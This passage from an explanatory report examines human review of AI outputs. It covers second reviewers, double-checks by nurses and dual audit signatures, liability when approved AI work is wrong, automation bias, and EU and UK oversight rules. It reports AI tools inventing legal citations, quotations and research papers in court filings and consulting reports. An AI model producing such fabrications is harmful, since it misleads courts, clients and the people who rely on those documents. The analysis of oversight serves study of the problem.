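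Naming could also make some judgements worse. Dao and colleagues cite research by Cianci and others in which audit partners became more aggressive about write-downs (reductions in the recorded value of an asset) after a naming or signature requirement. In auditing, "aggressive" usually means closer to what the client wants. The company under audit pays the auditor, so a partner may feel more accountable to the client as well as to investors. The laboratory experiments on accountability also found that people shifted their judgements towards what their audience wanted when they knew what that was.

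### What investors do with the name

The US database has had a clearer effect on investors. Early studies found little reaction in share prices when firms filed the forms. But Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that when one of a partner's clients announced a restatement, shares in the partner's other clients did worse than those of other companies affected by the news, by an average of 0.86 percentage points.

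Investors apparently use a partner's name to decide which other companies' accounts to doubt. This gives clients a reason to avoid partners with a bad record, but it doesn't show that partners have become more careful. Their doubt also harms companies whose own accounts may be sound. Aobdia advises the PCAOB, which created the rule, on the economics of auditing.

Even the forms contain mistakes. The PCAOB (2025) published guidance on filling them in because they accounted for a large number of the deficiencies its inspectors found.

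### Executives who certify their accounts

US chief executives and finance chiefs also have to certify their companies' accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. When the PCAOB proposed partner signatures in 2009, it argued that signing would increase accountability in the same way as these certifications do.

The certifications are hard to evaluate because the Act also created the PCAOB, introduced inspections of audit firms and required auditors of larger companies to examine those companies' internal controls. If accounts became more reliable after 2002, any of these changes could be the reason. Executives also have far more power over the accounts than an outside approver does, since they can order their staff to change them.

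### From audit partners to AI approvers

The US rule is a good guide to what happens when an organisation adds a public name to an approval step that already works. If a company already records who clicked "approve" and managers follow up on failures, showing the approver's name on the finished work will probably do little to improve accuracy. The audit studies are less informative about approvers who were previously anonymous even to their employers, because naming them could be a much bigger change than it was for audit partners.

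Partners can also do more than AI approvers to prevent mistakes, even if naming makes both equally keen to avoid them. Partners direct a team for weeks and can order more tests, consult a specialist or refuse to give an opinion until the client produces a missing document. An AI approver may see only a finished draft, with no record of how the system produced it, and have less than a minute to decide.

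Partners can also expect someone to recheck their work. PCAOB inspectors choose some audits to examine, partly based on the partner's history, and restatements reveal some of the remaining errors. Investors can then use the partner's identification number to find that partner's other audits. People who approve AI outputs, by contrast, may never learn about the errors they missed.

An organisation also needs a comparison group to tell whether naming its approvers has worked. It could get one by naming approvers in some teams a few months before the others.

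## Does a second approver catch what the first missed?

A second approver often catches some errors the first missed, but fewer than simple arithmetic would suggest. In a recent trial with nurses, a second check helped when the nurses were experienced and made no clear difference when they weren't. A second check can also fail outright, as a secondary review did at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

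### What two reviewers could catch

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, work separately, and can each send an output back. The first misses 40% of the errors. The second catches 60% of those, which adds another 24%, so together they catch 84%. In general, two independent reviewers with catch rates d₁ and d₂ catch this share of the errors:

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

Now suppose the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the work, and catches only 20% of the remaining errors. That adds 8%, and the pair catches 68%. With 60 wrong outputs in 1,000, the results would be:

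| Review | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 36 | 24 |
| Two, and the second sees the first's approval | 41 | 19 |
| Two independent reviewers | 50 | 10 |

A second reviewer also increases false rejections. If each reviewer independently rejects 1% of the 940 correct outputs, the pair sends back about 19 of them, compared with about nine for a single reviewer.

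Even reviewers who never speak to each other will catch less than 84% of errors if both find the same errors hard to spot. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another. Two programmers working separately would catch about 94% of the first kind and 15% of the second, or 55% overall if both were equally common. Applying the formula to the average catch rate would overestimate this at 66%.

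### How reviewers stop being independent

A second reviewer who sees that the first approved an output has good reason to expect it to be right. In the example, the first review cuts the share of wrong outputs from 6% to about 2.5%, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

Two reviewers who start from the same AI draft can also miss the same things. If the draft leaves out a symptom, neither has anything on the page to correct. The words "as needed" were missing from the draft of the dictated oxycodone prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored them.

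Reviewers may also rely on each other and put in less effort because they share the task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Other research found that people work harder when others are present, so the effect of a second reviewer is hard to predict.

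Social loafing can make two reviewers worse than one, because the first may relax as well as the second. If the first reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 45% because a colleague will check afterwards, and the colleague catches 20% of the remaining errors, the pair catches only 56%.

### Two people with one automated aid

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. In a flight simulator, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

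Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. Across both groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. If the two members of each pair had noticed unannounced events independently, individuals would have missed about 2.6 and pairs about 1.1, given that overall average. A difference that large would almost certainly have been significant in a study of this size, but an improvement of half an event might not have been.

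The same experiment tested the instructions and "Verify" prompts described earlier. Explaining automation bias to students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but adding a second person made no significant difference.

The co-pilots were a weak form of second approver, since they had sums to do and couldn't press the buttons themselves. A companion simulation at NASA Ames found that automation bias persisted among pilots working in pairs, but did not compare them with pilots flying alone.

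### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have the longest experience with second checks. Many require two nurses to verify a medicine before a patient receives it, particularly if the drug is dangerous. In an independent check, each nurse separately confirms details such as the drug and dose. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example "this is five milligrams of morphine", and the second only has to agree.

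Most double-checks in practice seem to be primed. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies, including one that observed nurses giving 5,140 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses did one for 1.0% of them and a primed check for 92.5%. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that the study found no link between double-checking and fewer errors. Because independent checks were so rare, this finding is evidence about primed checks.

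*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of independent checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour simulations, two nurses prepared medicines containing planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes both checking independently. The nurses had 640 chances in total to detect an error.

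| Nurses | One nurse | Two nurses | Two nurses, predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Experienced nurses came close to the prediction, which assumes that all errors are equally hard to catch. The less experienced nurses did no better with a second check, and their apparent decline could easily be due to chance.

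Social loafing may explain much of the difference. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If they caught 73% alone, they would have caught about 58% as first checkers. The second nurse would then have needed to catch only about a fifth of the remaining errors to bring the total to 67%. This rough reconstruction suggests that people rely on each other even when a rule requires them to check separately.

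Zhao and colleagues report that some junior nurses are reluctant to challenge senior nurses, and that nurses double-check more when they have less confidence in their colleagues. In a British children's hospital, nurses followed the double-checking rules more than 90% of the time for most steps, but independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. An independent check would be especially useful for that step, because two people who work out a dose separately will notice if their answers differ.

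### How good is the evidence on double-checks?

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, of which three were of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The review found too little evidence to show a benefit.

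The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, agreed that good studies were scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argued that hospitals should keep using double-checks selectively. ISMP's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites studies in which independent double-checks detected up to 95% of errors, and calculates that such a check could cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. This calculation treats the best reported result as typical. In the nurse trial, adding a second check reduced the share of errors missed from 33.7% to 22.3%, a fall of about a third. The same proportional fall would cut a 10% error rate to 6.6%.

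An earlier simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), also found a partial benefit. Pairs of nurses identified more errors than single nurses but still missed many.

Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, studied what happened to patients when a unit stopped requiring double-checks. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the study covered 37,968 doses of high-risk medicines for 4,417 patients over 40 months. Double-checks were not associated with fewer medication errors, shorter stays or fewer deaths. A double-check took 9.7 minutes on average and a single check 1.94 minutes, so double-checking 1,000 doses adds at least 129 hours. Other changes in the unit over those 40 months could have hidden a benefit, and deaths are a crude measure of whether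 a nurse caught a wrong dose.

Westbrook now campaigns to end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a colleague. The case is reasonable, but much of the evidence comes from one research group, since Westbrook led the nurse trial and the Australian hospital study and co-wrote the 2019 review. The trial also partly supports ISMP's position, because experienced nurses caught substantially more errors together.

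Hospitals often double-check more medicines than they have to. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) report in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* that regulation in England requires a second check only for intravenous drugs and medicines that need complex calculations. A study registered with ISRCTN, a clinical trials registry, will introduce a "safe single check" to prepare for a larger trial.

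### Two signatures on Taiwanese audits

Taiwan has required two audit partners to sign each public company's audit report since 1983. In *The Effect of the Dual-Signature Requirement on Audit Quality*, Lin and Duh give several reasons this might improve audits. Two partners may notice different things and can consult each other, a client would find it harder to win over both, and both have something to lose if the audit fails.

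Lin and Duh found that auditors issued more modified opinions (anything other than a clean report) after the rule took effect, but only for companies listed on the Taiwan Stock Exchange. Investors also responded more strongly to reported profits, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. But the study compares a few years around 1983, so other changes at the time could explain the results. The extra modified opinions may also reflect caution, perhaps because a mistake at a listed company would have worse consequences for the partners.

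*Investigating The Relationship Between CPA Attestation System and Legal Liability* is an interview study prompted by an accounting fraud at China Rebar. The two signing partners carry the same legal liability, but the first does more of the work and takes most of the reward, while the second receives a limited allowance. Second signers therefore had a reason to dislike the two-signature rule, and accountants had been calling for its abolition. The interviewees agreed that two signatures were no longer necessary to protect investors and that firms' own quality controls could replace them.

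The second signer's knowledge seems to matter. *The Impact of Auditors' Industrial Attestation Experience and Audit Workload* found fewer restatements when the second signer had more experience of the client's industry. The first signer's experience made no significant difference, possibly because measures of the whole firm's experience already captured it. Restatements were more common when the two signers had heavy workloads. All the audits had two signers, so these results can't show whether two are better than one, but they suggest that an overloaded second signer adds little.

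Making two parties liable also gives each a reason to leave the work to the other. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* finds this in a theoretical model of audits that two firms carry out together. Even when both are fully responsible on paper, each still saves effort if the other does the checking.

### When is a second person worth the cost?

Suppose each review in the first example takes six minutes. A second review of all 1,000 outputs would then take another 100 hours. An independent reviewer would catch about 14 more errors, or one every seven hours. A reviewer who sees the first approval and catches only 20% of the remaining errors would find about five, or one every 21 hours. Seven hours is easier to justify for catching a dangerous prescription than for catching a clumsy sentence in a newsletter.

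An organisation could instead use those 100 hours to give the first reviewer 12 minutes per output. This would catch more errors than adding the second reviewer who sees the approval if it raised the first reviewer's catch rate from 60% to more than 68%. To match an independent second reviewer, the rate would have to reach 84%. Extra time is the better choice when the first reviewer is too rushed to open the source documents. It won't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise the error, but a colleague from another specialism might recognise it.

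A different kind of check can add more than a second person doing the same one. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved 910 dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 800 of them. A second group of testers with the same 13.6% catch rate would have stopped only about 124, even if they had been fully independent of the first. In hospitals, according to Zhao and colleagues, barcode systems can complete five of the seven steps in a double-check by comparing the scanned patient and medicine with the electronic record. Boredom and deference to a senior nurse don't affect a scanner, but it can't detect that a correctly labelled drug was a bad choice for the patient.

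A second reviewer is most useful for serious errors that need human judgement, if they have the relevant expertise and reach their own answer before seeing the first reviewer's. An organisation that keeps the two sets of findings separate can also estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving mandatory double-checks for higher-risk cases. If the riskiest fifth of the outputs in the example contained 70% of the errors, an independent second review of that fifth would take 20 hours and catch about ten more errors, or about two hours per extra error caught.

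## Who is blamed when approved AI work is wrong?

The person who signed is usually held responsible, even if an AI system made the mistake and someone else set up the work. This gives an injured client or patient someone to seek redress from, but it makes the work safer only if the person held responsible could have caught the error or changed how the work was done.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

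On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy court in Manhattan for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The liquidators wanted, among other things, an order made before the other side had been notified. A judge deciding such a request relies even more than usual on the accuracy of the lawyers making it.

The motion contained citations and quotations that an AI tool had made up. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted the problem and raised it about a week later. On 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) sent the judge, Martin Glenn, a letter of apology with a list of corrections. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports around three dozen errors over three pages, including clerical errors that the firm did not blame on AI.

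Many of the errors looked plausible. For example, the firm had to correct the volume, page and year it gave for *In re Soundview Elite*, a real case. Anyone who looked up the citation could have found the mistake, but someone reading the motion for its argument would probably have missed it.

The firm already had a strict policy. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every citation from an AI tool. According to the letter, the people who prepared the motion didn't follow this policy. The firm also had a general review of legal citations, which *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) calls a secondary review, but it missed the errors too. The letter doesn't explain why. The reviewers may have opened the cases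 and overlooked the discrepancies, or they may never have opened them.

Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring practice, signed the letter within two days of learning about the errors and took responsibility for the failure to ensure that the motion was accurate. The letter does not name the person who drafted the motion or, as PYMNTS notes, the AI tool, but the court still had a senior partner to hold to account.

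The rule that lawyers are responsible for their filings settled who would answer for the errors, but neither the rule, the policy nor the second review prevented them. The people who found the errors had no part in approving the motion, and their client stood to gain if the motion was wrong.

### Signing for someone else's research

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, the split between doing the work and signing it was even clearer. One New York lawyer used ChatGPT for the research, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited, at least six of which did not exist. In 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge faulted the lawyers for failing as gatekeepers and for defending the fake cases after others had questioned them.

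Courts can hold lawyers responsible for AI errors even when the lawyers tried to keep AI out of their work. In *Reddy v. Saroya*, a Calgary lawyer had banned AI tools at his firm, but an outside contractor drafted a court document for him that contained invented citations. The Alberta Court of Appeal held that the lawyer "bears ultimate responsibility", according to Wilbur (2026) in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. The ban did not protect him, because he could still have looked up the citations before filing.

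### What the count of court cases can show

The data consultant Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Mukunda reported in April 2026 that it had grown from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. By 23 November it held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Lawyers were answerable for their filings throughout, which might suggest that the threat of punishment doesn't work.

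The figures can't support that conclusion. Charlotin only started collecting cases in April 2025, so the 90 entries come from the database's first weeks. Some of the growth came from older cases he found later, and press coverage probably prompted people to send him more.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many filings lawyers and others prepared with AI. Suppose they file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, and 1% contain an invented citation. If they file 200,000 two years later and 0.5% contain one, the number of bad filings rises from 100 to 1,000, even though filers make the error half as often.

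The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. If judges and opposing lawyers start checking citations more often, the count can rise even if filings contain no more errors than before.

Even a complete count of AI-assisted filings would not show whether the threat of sanctions deters lawyers from filing fabricated material, because there is no comparable group of lawyers who could do so without consequences. Without that threat, there might have been ten times as many cases, or the same number.

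*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions in the database involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Courts can penalise both groups, but only the lawyers risk losing a licence and a professional reputation. The two groups also differ in their training, their research tools and how much they file, so the smaller number of lawyers isn't evidence that this risk deters them.

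Robert reports that the count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full three months, though he may add more as he finds them. He believes better AI is the main reason for the fall. If he is right, the number of bad filings can fall a long way without approvers becoming more careful.

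Liability isn't always enough to prevent errors. A New York lawyer had to attend a hearing in August 2025 to explain false citations, and a few days before it he submitted another brief that contained more. The judge wrote that neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had dissuaded him, according to the National Law Review. He is an extreme example, and Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

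### Withdrawn consulting reports

Consulting reports usually carry the firm's name, so the firm answers publicly for any invented sources in them. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a $290,000 government report on the welfare system. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes references to nonexistent research papers and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the errors and added a disclosure that it had used AI, but maintained that the changes did not affect the report's findings. An Australian senator argued that Deloitte should have returned the whole fee.

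Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, found the problem when he saw that the report credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He was suspicious at once because he knew her work. A general editor at Deloitte might have needed to search for the book, though that would have taken only a minute or two.

Other firms have had similar trouble:

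- Deloitte Canada cited made-up papers in a report on health-care staffing for a provincial government. Fortune (2025) quotes the firm as standing by its recommendations while correcting "a small number" of citations.
- EY Canada removed a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes, as Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* describes.
- KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading.
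- PwC published reports in the Middle East with fake footnotes, including a web address that ended in "chatgpt.com", according to Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*.

Only five of the 45 citations in the KPMG report pointed accurately to real sources, according to a GPTZero analysis cited in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has an interest in publicising such failures. KPMG told the press that it expects its staff to apply "human oversight to validate content", according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. Either staff did not follow this policy, or they did and still missed the faulty citations.

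Apart from the Australian report, for which Deloitte refunded part of its fee, the visible harm to these firms was mostly embarrassment. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular partner approved each report, or whether anyone who did faced consequences. A client can get a correction or a refund from the firm without knowing this. But if no individual at the firm was responsible for opening the sources, everyone involved could assume somebody else had done it.

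### The moral crumple zone

The lawyers in these cases could have looked up the citations. Many people who work with automated systems have far less control over the result, and they may get the blame anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

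One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish argues that it gave too little attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

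A fatal crash in Arizona shows how blame can be divided. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the operator to step in. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

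Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US safety investigators named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators inadequately and doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention to automation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road. The idea of the crumple zone is useful here because it draws attention to causes other than her conduct. An operator who puts the phone away will still get bored after hours in a car that almost always drives correctly, and only Uber could turn the emergency brakes back on.

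People can also use the idea as an excuse. A senior lawyer with access to a legal database and the power to delay a filing has plenty of control, no matter how the error got into the draft. A clinician who has less than a minute to review each AI-drafted message, and no say in how many there are, is much closer to the person Elish describes.

### How people divide blame between a human and a machine

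When a human and a machine both make a mistake, people tend to blame the human more. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car, with one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both did, the machine's share of the blame fell.

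Approved AI work that turns out to be wrong is like the crashes with two mistakes, because the AI got something wrong and the approver failed to stop it. People might judge the approver even more harshly than the driver, because someone approving a letter has more time.

Juries may also judge professionals by whether they agreed with the AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a made-up lawsuit. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and the patient had suffered serious harm. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. These are the shares of participants who sided with the patient:

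| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

In one experiment, jurors judged a radiologist who missed the same problem in every scenario. They were much harsher when the AI had caught the problem. When the AI had also missed it, they were not clearly more lenient than when the radiologist had used no AI. The experiment had roughly 130 people in each group, so it could have failed to detect a moderate benefit to the radiologist.

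Jurors in two further groups also learned how often the AI made mistakes, which made them more lenient. When they knew how often the AI raised false alarms, about half sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case, down from 73%. The drop was smaller in the cancer case. An approver who rejects an AI's advice therefore has a better defence if the organisation has measured the system's error rate and kept the figures.

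In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The experiment varied the AI's advice and whether the doctor accepted it. When the AI recommended the standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended an unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard treatment did not get a similar benefit.

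Both experiments suggest that agreeing with the AI can be legally safer for the professional, whether or not it is better for the patient. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow up everything the AI flags, even those findings that look like false alarms. However, the mock jurors read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and debate the case together. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury.

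Similar pressures exist outside the laboratory. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Many did not consider it especially reliable but preferred to use it because it made their decisions less risky for them personally. The paper also discusses NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. US doctors who prescribe against its recommendations can be flagged as overprescribers, which could affect their licences.

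### The case for making the approver liable

Supporters of personal responsibility argue that a named approver gives victims at least one person who has to explain what happened. Someone whose benefits stopped because of a court judgment invented by AI can't cross-examine a language model. The employer may blame the software company, which may reply that its terms told customers to check the output. But victims can get compensation without a named approver, because employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work, and they usually have more money than the approver.

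A stronger argument is that professionals can refuse to take part in an unsafe workflow. A lawyer who could lose their licence has a good reason to tell a manager that the motion will go out tomorrow instead of tonight. The manager can't easily replace them with an unqualified person, because the court requires a lawyer's signature. This gives the lawyer more bargaining power than most office workers have when they object to a deadline. The argument is much weaker for a junior employee whom the company could quickly replace.

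The economic case is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose looking up the citations in a brief costs $50 of a lawyer's time, and one brief in 200 contains an invented case that would cost the client $20,000. The expected harm is $100 a brief, so the check is worth doing. A lawyer will do it if they have to pay for the harm, but otherwise they save $50 by skipping it. This reasoning fits invented citations well because the lawyer can find them without help from the company that made the AI.

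### When liability reaches the wrong person

The same economic reasoning weighs against holding approvers liable when someone else controls their time, their tools and the number of items they review. Suppose an employer could spend $10,000 on extra reviewing time and prevent 20 errors that would each cost a customer $2,000, or $40,000 in total. The employer will pay for the extra time if it is liable for that harm, but if the approver is liable instead, the employer saves $10,000 by changing nothing. In this example, the spending saves the employer money only if it bears more than a quarter of the harm.

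A vendor may be able to make its AI drafting tool link every quotation to its source, which would help thousands of approvers at once. It gains less from building that feature if its contracts leave all the losses with customers' staff, although customers may still choose a competitor that offers it.

Approvers can demand higher pay for taking on the risk, as economists would point out, which would shift the cost back to the employer and restore some of its incentive. But to ask for the right amount, approvers would have to know how many errors they were likely to miss. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation mostly thought the AI drafts were safe, yet they missed most of the wrong ones. Approvers who underestimate the risk that much will ask for too little.

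Personal liability is also limited in practice by what the approver can pay. An employee who approves something that causes a $5 million loss can't pay for it, so most of the loss falls on the victim unless the employer or an insurer covers it. Once a potential loss exceeds what the approver could pay, a larger one gives them no additional financial reason to be careful.

Approvers can still share the blame. The employer can answer for how many items it gave the approver and how much time it allowed, while the approver answers for how they used that time. When responsibility is shared, each party may leave the work to the other, as the theoretical model of joint audits predicted. The split works best when each party's duty is specific, because "the approver opens every cited case" is easier to enforce than "everyone is responsible for quality."

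### Not looking, and looking but deferring

How much blame an approver deserves also depends on what they did with the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, people follow the machine without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong kind, they follow it despite having seen the contrary evidence.

They treat the weak kind as negligence, at least when the stakes are high, because the person ought to have looked. The lawyer who signed the brief in *Mata* without reading the cases is a clear example. The strong kind is a different failure, in which the person looked but then gave the machine's answer more authority than their own judgement or the other evidence deserved.

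In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 67 of 560 estimates, they adopted AI advice that contradicted their first assessment. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

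The 29 improvements make it harder to assign blame. A pathologist who changes an estimate doesn't know whether the change will be one of the 29 or one of the 38. If a hospital punishes only the 38, it judges people by their luck as well as their reasoning. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, particularly when the machine is much more reliable than people at a task they can't check themselves.

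A fairer test is what the approver knew at the time. In an example from Jovchevski and colleagues, a loan officer thinks that a small-business applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, but an AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few people with this kind of income, but accepts the label because the system is usually accurate. The officer has ignored a specific reason to doubt this label. If nobody had told the officer about the gap in the data, the officer would deserve much less blame for the same decision, and the employer or vendor who knew about the gap would deserve more.

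The evidence must also be accessible to the approver. Jovchevski and colleagues count it as accessible only if someone with the expertise expected in that role could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. If poor design or an impossible workload makes the evidence impractical to check, they don't consider the resulting error automation bias. A doctor who approves a wrong dose with the patient's kidney results open on the same screen has been careless. If the results were in another hospital's system that the doctor could not open, the people to question are those who asked for a signature without providing access.

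## What do laws and professional rules demand of an approver?

Most rules on human review require the approver to understand the AI's output, consider other relevant information and have the power to overrule it. Very few require anyone to show that approvers catch errors. Laws on AI and automated decisions mainly put duties on organisations, while the older rules for lawyers and engineers put them on the person who signs.

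### European rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or judge whether someone is likely to repay a loan. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the company that makes such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, notice when something is going wrong, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The company must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

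These duties require the maker to equip overseers, so a maker could fulfil all of them while the overseers still missed most errors. Reading about automation bias did not stop Skitka's students from following many wrong directions. A separate article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

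Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

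Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Regulators don't accept that an organisation can escape this restriction by having someone click "approve", although a literal reading of the article would allow it. In 2019, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation, must have the authority and competence to go against it, and must weigh it against all the available data.

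In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores for banks and argued that it made no decisions itself, since the banks decided whether to lend. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation that supplies scores therefore can't assume that a loan officer's signature takes it outside Article 22.

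Breaking these rules can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations that set out which cases count as meaningful involvement. The Act requires much less of the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the restrictions on automated decisions as long as the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if nobody uses it.

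For everyone else, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) fills in the test. ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, at a point where the review can change the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

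The ICO expects a human to be involved in every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. It also tells organisations to record how the human was involved. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before any particular decision.

This guidance is still a draft and, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), will inform a later statutory code of practice. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

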